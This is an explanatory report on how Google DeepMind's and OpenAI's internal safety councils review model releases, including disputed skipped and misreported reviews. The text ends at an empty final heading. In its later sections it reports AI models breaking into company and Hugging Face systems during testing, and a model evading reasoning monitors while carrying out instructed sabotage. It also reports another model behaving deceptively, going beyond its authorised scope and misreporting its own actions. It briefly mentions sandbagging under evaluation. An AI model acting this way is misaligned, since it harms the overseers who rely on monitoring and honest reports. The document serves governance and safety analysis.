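# Internal safety councils at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and what they mean for safety staff

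## How internal safety councils work, and Google DeepMind's two councils

An internal safety council is a group within an AI company or its board that reviews research, models or releases for risk. The company appoints its members and writes its rules. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has two councils, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) and the AGI Safety Council (ASC). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with its investor Microsoft, and OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

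All four exist because a developer mostly decides for itself when a model is ready. They differ a good deal in how far they constrain that decision.

### From testing to release

The details vary by company, but the process is roughly the same. Staff test a new model, partly with standard evaluations and partly through red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They then add safeguards, test again and write up the results. A review group reads the write-up and gives advice. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and a board may oversee them.

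Much of the detail never reaches the reviewers. In its *Progress Report* (2026) on managing AI risk, Google says a single red team ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. Reviewers can hardly read all of that, so they depend on whoever selects what they read.

A review group with advisory power can only make recommendations, which executives can ignore without breaking any rule. A group with the power to halt can stop a release against management's wishes. Approval power falls between the two. A committee whose sign-off is required can block a launch, but if it is made up of the company's own executives, management is still making the decision.

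| Body | Founded | Members | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSC | No date given; in place by September 2024 | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim and Helen King; others unnamed | Advisory, as Google DeepMind now describes it |
| ASC | No date given; in place by early 2025 | Led by Shane Legg; others unnamed | Advisory, as Google DeepMind now describes it |
| DSB | Processes date from 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI representatives | Review before release, with disputes over skipped reviews |
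| SSC | 2024 | OpenAI directors | Power to halt |

To judge an internal safety council, it helps to know what triggers its reviews, whether it receives raw test results or a summary by the people who want to launch, what it may decide, who can remove its members, and whether outsiders can check its record or must rely on the company's account. The trigger matters because a council that reviews projects only when their teams ask will miss those whose teams don't.

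### The Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind's undated public page, *Responsibility & Safety*, lists Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and King, its vice-president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the RSC. The page predates a reorganisation in August and September 2026, so either co-chair may have changed since.

The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, the company's published standards for its AI work. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from the laboratory's head of product policy, gave the same remit in September 2024. This remit is broad, covering partnerships with outside organisations and research that never becomes a product. But the principles belong to Google, which revised them in 2025.

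It is less clear what triggers a review. Google DeepMind describes the RSC as "advising and partnering with research and product teams on our highest impact work", but the page does not specify who decides which work qualifies, how they decide, or what a team must hand over.

The phrase "advising and partnering" matters because an adviser has less power than an approver. An adviser can suggest another round of tests, a different partner or a narrower release, but the team's leaders can reject the suggestion, whereas they cannot go past a step that needs approval without the approver's consent. A partner also joins the project early and gains a stake in its success, which makes the advice better informed but makes the partner less likely to say no.

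Google reported in February 2026 that a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, "approves model releases", while applications built on the models go through separate reviews. Google did not mention the RSC or the ASC in that description of its governance forums. The RSC probably shapes a project while it is under way and the forum makes the final decision, perhaps with some of the same people on both. Google did not say there who sits on the forum. If its members are the executives who run Gemini, its approval is simply a decision by management.

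### The AGI Safety Council

Shane Legg, the lab's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads the ASC. It focuses on extreme risks from powerful future systems, a narrower and more distant concern than the RSC's. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that the ASC analyses AGI risk and best practices and makes recommendations on safety measures. It works with the RSC to evaluate AGI research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles.

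The same post gives an idea of what such analysis covers. It sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm, for instance in a cyberattack. Misalignment means that the system pursues a goal its users did not intend. In the post's example, an assistant asked to book cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system to take seats that other people already hold. Possible remedies include restricting access to dangerous capabilities and using a second AI system to monitor the first.

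Legg co-wrote that post with Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah and Four Flynn, but it does not identify the other three as members of the council. So the only person publicly attached to the ASC is Legg, its leader, who also helped write the approach on which the council would advise. He is well placed to understand that approach but poorly placed to judge it independently.

Google's AGI Futures Council is newer and more senior than the ASC, and covers some of the same topics. It consists of members of Google's senior management and of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It makes recommendations to that board and to management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety. Like the ASC, it is advisory, and some of the people it advises are also its members. Google did not explain how the two councils relate to each other.

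### Which body reviews a model at a capability threshold

Google DeepMind's clearest rules on releasing models are in its frontier safety framework. A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its strongest models and responding to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists twelve companies that have one. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, published in April 2026.

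The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability thresholds at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind has defined CCLs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research, where the worry is a model that greatly accelerates or automates AI development. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm.

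Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run early-warning evaluations to see how close it comes to each CCL. For each CCL they also set an alert threshold, designed to be reached before the CCL itself. When a model reaches that threshold, staff analyse the risk, with internal and external experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards. A plan may also include updating the alert threshold, if staff judge that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

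Once a model reaches a tracked or critical level, staff must assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. At a critical level, they must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that this risk is acceptable. The model can then be released externally only after "the appropriate governance function" determines that the residual risk is acceptable.

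Someone must therefore give approval, but Google DeepMind does not say who. The framework's three-sentence section on governance structure refers to "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" and does not mention a council.

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an archived copy of the earlier February 2025 text, lists the ASC and the RSC among the bodies that would review and approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. On paper, the two councils once had more than advisory power over at least one step. They may still have it if either of them is the "governance function" in version 3.1, but this is unclear from the current text.

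A member of the research organisation GovAI, writing in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and the stricter security standard but called the governance section thin. They said it does not settle who can block a deployment, how escalation works or what happens when internal teams disagree. Similar questions apply to the councils.

The approval rule also has limits. For misuse risks it covers external release only, so the company can go on developing a model and using it internally without this approval. For risks from machine-learning research and misalignment, it extends to high-risk internal use as well. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, gave the reason for including such use: large-scale internal deployments can be dangerous too. (King, who co-wrote that post, is the RSC's co-chair, so at least one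 person on the council has a hand in the framework, whatever the council's formal role in it.)

When reviewers weigh misuse risk, they may take into account what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind treats the marginal risk of its own release as probably low. This is reasonable for any single decision, but across the industry it means the least careful developer can lower the safety standard for the others.

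### Two Gemini models on the route

When Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in February 2026, it was Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks company policies, reported that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Under version 2.0, a response plan would then have gone to bodies such as the RSC and the ASC. Version 3.0 had replaced it by then, and it is unclear which body handled the alert.

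More has been published about Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and begin with a limited release, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This fits the framework, in which the scope of a deployment counts towards the residual risk. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach to the model's safety and security.

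Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from the same month, is organised closely around the framework. Staff assessed Argon against the critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for cyberattacks and for manipulation, and independent external testers examined it in all three areas. In the first area, staff also considered whether the model might recognise that it was being evaluated and deliberately underperform. On machine-learning research, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI development, though some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. The report also covers safeguards, monitoring after launch and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

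If the process Google described in February still applied in the autumn, the Launch Review forum approved the release after the assessments. The report's frontier-safety chapter is organized by risk rather than by decision, so readers can learn much more about what staff measured than about who weighed the measurements. Outsiders can't tell whether the RSC or the ASC pushed for the limited release, opposed it or had no part in it.

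On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced another model in the family, for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Releases at this pace make a less prominent part of the framework more important. A later version of a model needs a fresh critical capability assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Whoever makes that judgement therefore decides whether the full process starts.

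### What outsiders can check

Google DeepMind does not publish the councils' minutes, votes or full membership, or a list of the projects they have refused or changed. Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. If a council never refuses a project, it may be approving projects without scrutinizing them, or teams may be dropping their weakest proposals before the council sees them. Telling these apart would require some record of what teams proposed and what they changed after advice.

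Outsiders get the safety reports and model cards instead, and Google controls when those appear. In the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the model had gone through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that documentation was forthcoming. A week later Google still had not published any, so outsiders could not yet tell how good the tests had been.

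External testing has grown since then. For Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators including Apollo Research. But even a sound assessment of a model reveals little about whether a council's advice changed anything. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers governance more directly. Google led none of its six domains, while Anthropic led five, including governance, and OpenAI led the other.

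### Review by insiders

Google's case for its arrangement is that reviewers are close to the work they review. In Google DeepMind's *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly*, Ibrahim wrote of joining the laboratory largely because its founders and staff shared a focus on positive social impact. Google describes its responsible development work as "fully embedded" in research and product development. Reviewers who know the work hear of a project early, can tell a worrying result from a noisy one, and can change a design while that is still easy. An outside reviewer would tend to arrive late and see what the company chose to show.

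The objection is that these reviewers answer to the managers whose projects they review. It became stronger in August 2026, when Google changed the laboratory's leadership. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for both Gemini's development and the Gemini app. If Ibrahim still co-chairs the RSC as chief operating officer, then advising against a Gemini project means opposing the work of the person who runs Ibrahim's own laboratory. In his message to the same staff, Pichai wrote, "We have to continue to move fast".

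Weeks later Google moved a team of about 90 people who assess AI's risks and social effects out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says staff feared for the independence of their research. They also feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work, without which they thought they might not know which questions to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported the same worry about independence, and another about the team's ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

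Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The two sides disagreed about whom the reviewers should be close to. Some team members asked to transfer to research groups staying in Google DeepMind, but the company turned them down. The team is not the RSC, and neither account describes a change to the council's membership. But the council's chairs are also company employees, and nothing in Google's published rules protects their seats.

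## The Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board and the disputed reviews

Google DeepMind publishes so little about its councils that outsiders can't tell whether a team has ever bypassed one. They know more about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together, because former OpenAI directors and employees, some under oath, have described specific reviews that were skipped or misreported.

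The DSB was a joint body because either company could release an OpenAI model to the public. Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine, so a check on OpenAI alone would have left Microsoft free to launch first.

### The design on paper

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper on its AI safety policies for the UK AI Safety Summit. The board's processes dated from 2021. Microsoft and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means its use inside another product.

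For each review, staff prepared files showing how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The evidence could include adversarial testing, or red teaming, and third-party evaluations "as appropriate". The review also covered "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do, since language models often develop abilities in training that their developers did not plan. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model as part of a product, where it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the joint process.

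As far as either design is public, this one is better than the RSC's in one respect, because a threshold triggers the review. But someone must still decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and that is hard before anyone knows what the model can do, which the review was partly meant to find out.

When Microsoft described the DSB, it did not name the members, give a voting rule, or say whether a refusal would bind both companies. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the public details opaque, which still seems fair. The best evidence on whether decisions were binding comes from India, where Microsoft went ahead without approval and apparently faced no consequences.

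It is also unclear whether the DSB still exists. In December 2023 OpenAI announced its own advisory group to review safety reports, as Tong reported for Reuters. That group may have taken over some of the DSB's work, but OpenAI could have both an internal group and a joint one.

The name causes trouble too. In May 2026 several witnesses discussed the DSB at a trial in California, and some reports of their testimony treated it as OpenAI's own. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), a newsletter item, did so while describing the India test, which other accounts say bypassed a joint board. So this is almost certainly the same body. It is not OpenAI's board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, or that board's Safety and Security Committee. (Below, "directors" always means members of OpenAI's board of directors.)

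### How the accounts came out

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned within days, and two of the directors who had voted to fire him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

Toner was more specific in a May 2024 podcast interview, saying that Altman had given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a blog's history of the company, attributes this line to the whole board, but it was Toner's. According to Fortune (2024), she and McCauley had just argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself.

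OpenAI's new board rejected the two women's account of events. It cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the new board, WilmerHale rejected the idea that any AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. That finding could be correct even if Altman had misinformed the directors about a safety review.

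Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later published some of the details in her 2025 book, *The Optimist*. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in the New Yorker that drew on internal memos and more than 100 interviews. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), they wrote that the memos amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

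The trial began the same month. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had sued Altman, the company, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024 for betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). They cited testimony from Toner, former chief technology officer Mira Murati and former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

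Many of these people had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley had voted to fire Altman, and Toner had also clashed with him over a research paper. Musk owns a competitor. So documents and the companies' own admissions matter a good deal here, and there is one such admission, about India.

### The GPT-4 enhancements

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. These numbers come from Hagey's account, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

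Farrow tells much the same story without the count. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes a thread in which he wrote that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. The two versions are compatible, but both appear to rest largely on what Toner learned, so Farrow's adds less support than an independent account would.

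The jury in Musk's case later heard a deposition from Toner, but Hagey had published the count a year earlier, so it does not depend on the trial. The papers Toner asked for would be better evidence than anyone's memory because they should show what the DSB had approved and when, but they do not appear to be public.

The explanation may be innocent. Altman may have thought the other two approvals were about to come through, or mistaken a favourable discussion for a decision. Either way, the directors had false information about the DSB's work until one of them asked for the paperwork.

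This episode concerns a false report, though some retellings describe it as an unsafe launch. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, which left time to review the other two enhancements. An enhancement that lacked approval in December had not necessarily been released to anyone.

### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had completed its review. This episode has the strongest evidence of the three, though Microsoft denied a central part of it for a long time.

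Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot in February 2023. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, the chatbot produced messages saying that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently seen similar behavior months earlier. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

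Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made the accusation about the DSB to the New York Times in June 2024, in a report the NZ Herald also carried. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran the test without the DSB's approval. He said the DSB then learned of it through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. His account was second-hand, and the claim that Bing was running GPT-4 was something that "some OpenAI employees believed".

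Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this, saying the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Microsoft's denial weakened the accusation. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* called the India claim Kokotajlo's "sole specific complaint" in the article, noted the denial, and warned readers not to expect anything jaw-dropping.

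Microsoft later reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the confirmation after the New Yorker investigation. The confirmation shows which model Microsoft used but does not, by itself, show what the DSB had approved. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team until the company disbanded it in 2024, addressed that question under oath. She told the court that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it, as Shopifreaks reported.

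Microsoft may have made its earlier statements in good faith, since a test that began with older models in 2020 could have switched to GPT-4 two years later without the press office hearing of it. For the same reason, Bing's strange behaviour in India does not establish which model was running. Shaw's reference to a predecessor body is harder to explain, because Microsoft had written in 2023 that the joint DSB's processes dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 had gone through them. Perhaps the companies set up the process first and gave the board its final form later.

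It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test, but its leadership did not know about it at the time. Both can be true if more junior staff gave the advice.

McCauley learned of the test from an employee, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey presents this as Altman's failure to tell the directors, and McCauley testified at the trial that she was concerned Altman was not forthcoming. But Altman could have withheld the information only if he knew about the test. If he did, he kept a breach of the company's main release check from the people who oversaw him. If he did not, OpenAI's largest partner had given the public OpenAI's most powerful model without his finding out, which is also worrying.

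Staff who did know remember little reaction. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored", which fits Kokotajlo's account that the DSB did nothing.

This story is sometimes confused with OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into a Bing chatbot. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning in 2023, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning seems to have been about launching the chatbot at all. Ignoring a partner's warning is different from skipping a review, and a company can do either without the other.

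### GPT-4 Turbo

In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. Before its release, Altman reportedly told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model from the DSB's review. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, did not confirm this.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the trial, contending that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Schizer, an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving an opinion on how directors should respond if Molo was right, so the testimony is not evidence for Molo's claims.

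Murati's evidence matters more because she took part in the conversation. She too testified under oath. If any of Kwon's written messages from the time survive, they would help check both her memory and Altman's.

Reports conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo eventually went through a review. Even if someone falsely claimed that the model was exempt, Murati or someone else could have insisted on a review. A dated decision by the DSB would settle the question.

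One could also reasonably argue that the model did not need a full review, since the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4 and a cheaper version might not have crossed any new capability threshold. (Google DeepMind has a similar rule for later versions of its models.) But Microsoft and OpenAI had defined those thresholds together, so it is odd for one company's lawyers to decide that a model fell below them. If this was the reason, Altman could also have told Murati so instead of citing a legal opinion that the general counsel did not confirm.

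### Reviews skipped, reviews misreported and directors not told

The three episodes involve different faults.

| Episode | Review skipped | Review misreported | Directors not told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 enhancements, late 2022 | Not established | Yes, on Toner's account | Misinformed until Toner asked for documents |
| India test, 2022 | Yes, the test began before the review was complete | Not the main complaint | Yes, though it is unclear when Altman knew |
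| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Unsettled | Yes, if Altman claimed an exemption that the lawyers had not given | Not established |

Microsoft was responsible for the skipped review in India. To prevent another, the DSB would have needed power over Microsoft, such as a contract that made the board's approval a condition of using the model. OpenAI would have struggled to enforce this by withholding the model, since it was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raises the more general worry that if OpenAI has to share its models, its own caution may matter less than Microsoft's. The post also gives reasons to doubt that Microsoft had full access to them, partly because Bing Chat ran on a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI had already refined with human feedback. That is a problem for reviewers too, since approval of one version may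 be weak evidence that another is safe.

Campbell testified that the model tested in India without the review posed no great risk but that the precedent was important. Nobody has tied serious harm to the test, and GPT-4 is weak by today's standards. Still, a company cannot safely reserve its reviews for dangerous models, because it needs the reviews to find out which models are dangerous. If staff learn in an easy case that a launch can go ahead before its review, they are likely to remember it in a harder case with more commercial pressure. Kokotajlo complained more broadly that OpenAI's safety protocols, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down.

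Even the reviews that took place may have been of little value. In the deposition, Toner described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", and said the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the Verge. This suggests the methods improved, but it also means that an approval in 2022 was weaker evidence of safety than the word implies. Toner's complaint about the two missing approvals doesn't depend on the quality of the reviews, however, because the directors needed to know what the DSB had decided either way.

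Misreporting is easier to fix than a skipped review. In 2022 the directors heard about the DSB's decisions from Altman, whose company wanted to launch the product, and they found the error only because Toner asked for documents. If the DSB had been required to send them every decision directly, they would have seen the error without anyone having to distrust the chief executive. OpenAI adopted something close to this in December 2023, a month after Altman's firing. Under the framework Tong described, the new advisory group sends its safety reports to both executives and directors. Executives still make the decisions, but the directors can reverse them.

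This kind of reporting rule would help less in a case like India, because it covers reviews that take place and the launch there came before the review. McCauley found out about it because an employee chose to tell her.

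## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's directors set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Of the four internal safety councils, it has the clearest power to hold back a release. But no public evidence shows that it has ever used that power.

### From an advisory group to an independent committee

At first the SSC could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI chose four directors to lead it: board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). The chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security also joined. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days, so the people who ran those processes helped review them.

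Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role could draw scrutiny. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that some observers worried a panel of insiders would provide little or no independent oversight.

Four months later, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Its new chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the five employees left the committee.

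The committee also gained a new power to oversee model launches "along with the full board", with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". A delay with no time limit can amount to a refusal, but the wording leaves it unclear whether the committee can act alone. This matters because Altman, who had just left the committee, was still on the board.

Later descriptions of the power differ. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, an Associated Press story, wrote that the committee can halt a release. Kolter told O'Brien that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which is weaker if management can refuse the request. Kolter was probably speaking loosely, since OpenAI had used the word "authority" a year earlier. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*,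 retold in Ukrainian a September 2026 TechCrunch report that gives the committee the final say on new models.

The committee's control over the safety rules is less certain. In 2024 OpenAI planned a single safety framework for model launches, which the committee would approve. But under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet Californian and European law, the legal department runs the process for changing the rules, and the company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", which sounds weaker than approval. The two frameworks may cover different rules, though, so the committee may not have lost any authority.

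### The agreements with California and Delaware

Until late 2025, the committee's existence depended on OpenAI's board, which had already changed the committee's members and powers once and could have done so again.

That October, OpenAI reached agreements with Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that let it adopt a structure better suited to raising capital and making a profit. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation formally controls the corporation, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board.

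According to O'Brien, the central promise of the agreements is that decisions about safety and security must come before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not on the for-profit's, so Bonta's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI gives him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions. An observer normally has no vote. Kolter is the only person besides Bonta named in the memorandum.

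Kolter said the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had. Mostly, they make those powers more durable, because OpenAI would now have to answer to two state regulators as well as its critics if it weakened the committee.

The commitments will probably be hard to enforce. To show that OpenAI had put money before safety, a regulator would need to know what the directors knew and why they decided as they did, and the committee keeps its proceedings confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, was "cautiously optimistic" about the commitments but said they could turn out to be just "words on paper".

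### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework overlaps with it and describes much of the process before a release. It covers severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The risks it addresses are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control (when people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model), and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

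Staff first run evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous abilities and can be repeated cheaply across many models. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. Because a high score does not prove that it has, staff may follow up with red teaming by human experts, outside consultations and more expensive third-party tests. They treat the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when staff could not rule it out.

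Staff then add safeguards and judge the risk that remains. If that risk is too high, OpenAI must reduce it before deploying the model. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and outside experts may help it. This is probably the internal group that OpenAI announced in December 2023. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement.

Under the December 2023 rules, executives decide whether to release a model, and the directors can reverse that decision. The company's leaders brief the SSC on the safety evaluations for each major release. The SSC and the full board can then delay the release until OpenAI deals with their concerns. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release, and it meets representatives of the safety and security teams. Those meetings give it a source of information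 other than the executives who want to launch.

The committee's power to stop a release has two weak points. Neither the 2024 announcement nor the Frontier Governance Framework defines a "major" release, so management may in practice decide which models the committee hears about. The documents also don't specify how long before a launch the committee must be briefed. If it hears about a problem a month ahead, it can ask for new tests, but if it hears the day before, when customers are already waiting, it will need to be much more certain to stop the release.

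### Hugging Face and the two Astra models

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

GPT-6 Astra, which the company was then developing, was not involved. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring. It waited longer to allow certain larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. One large run restarted on 28 August.

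On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

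Given the evidence on Astra, a reasonable committee could have approved the release or asked for more time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors that read its written reasoning.

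What the SSC did is not publicly known, and OpenAI's two posts about the release do not mention the committee. If it does have the final say, it presumably either approved Astra or chose not to intervene. Management clearly wanted to release the model and did so.

Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

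This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but much weaker evidence that the SSC can, because Jain is part of management and neither report credits the committee with the decision. The committee may have pushed for it privately, or executives may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to object. A better test of the committee's power would be a case where it refused a launch that management wanted, but there is no public example of that.

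The committee's response to the July break-in is also hard to trace. OpenAI's account of the training pause does not identify who ordered it. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incident, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety since the break-in. The committee may have acted without disclosing it. In 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, and he may have treated the break-in the same way.

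A power over releases would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during internal testing. The SSC's remit includes the processes that guide model development, so it could have questioned how OpenAI isolated its models. But the only power to intervene that OpenAI spelled out in 2024 was the power to delay a release. To stop a training run, the committee would presumably have to persuade management or the full board. That is a serious gap if a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it.

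### Paul Christiano and the committee's independence

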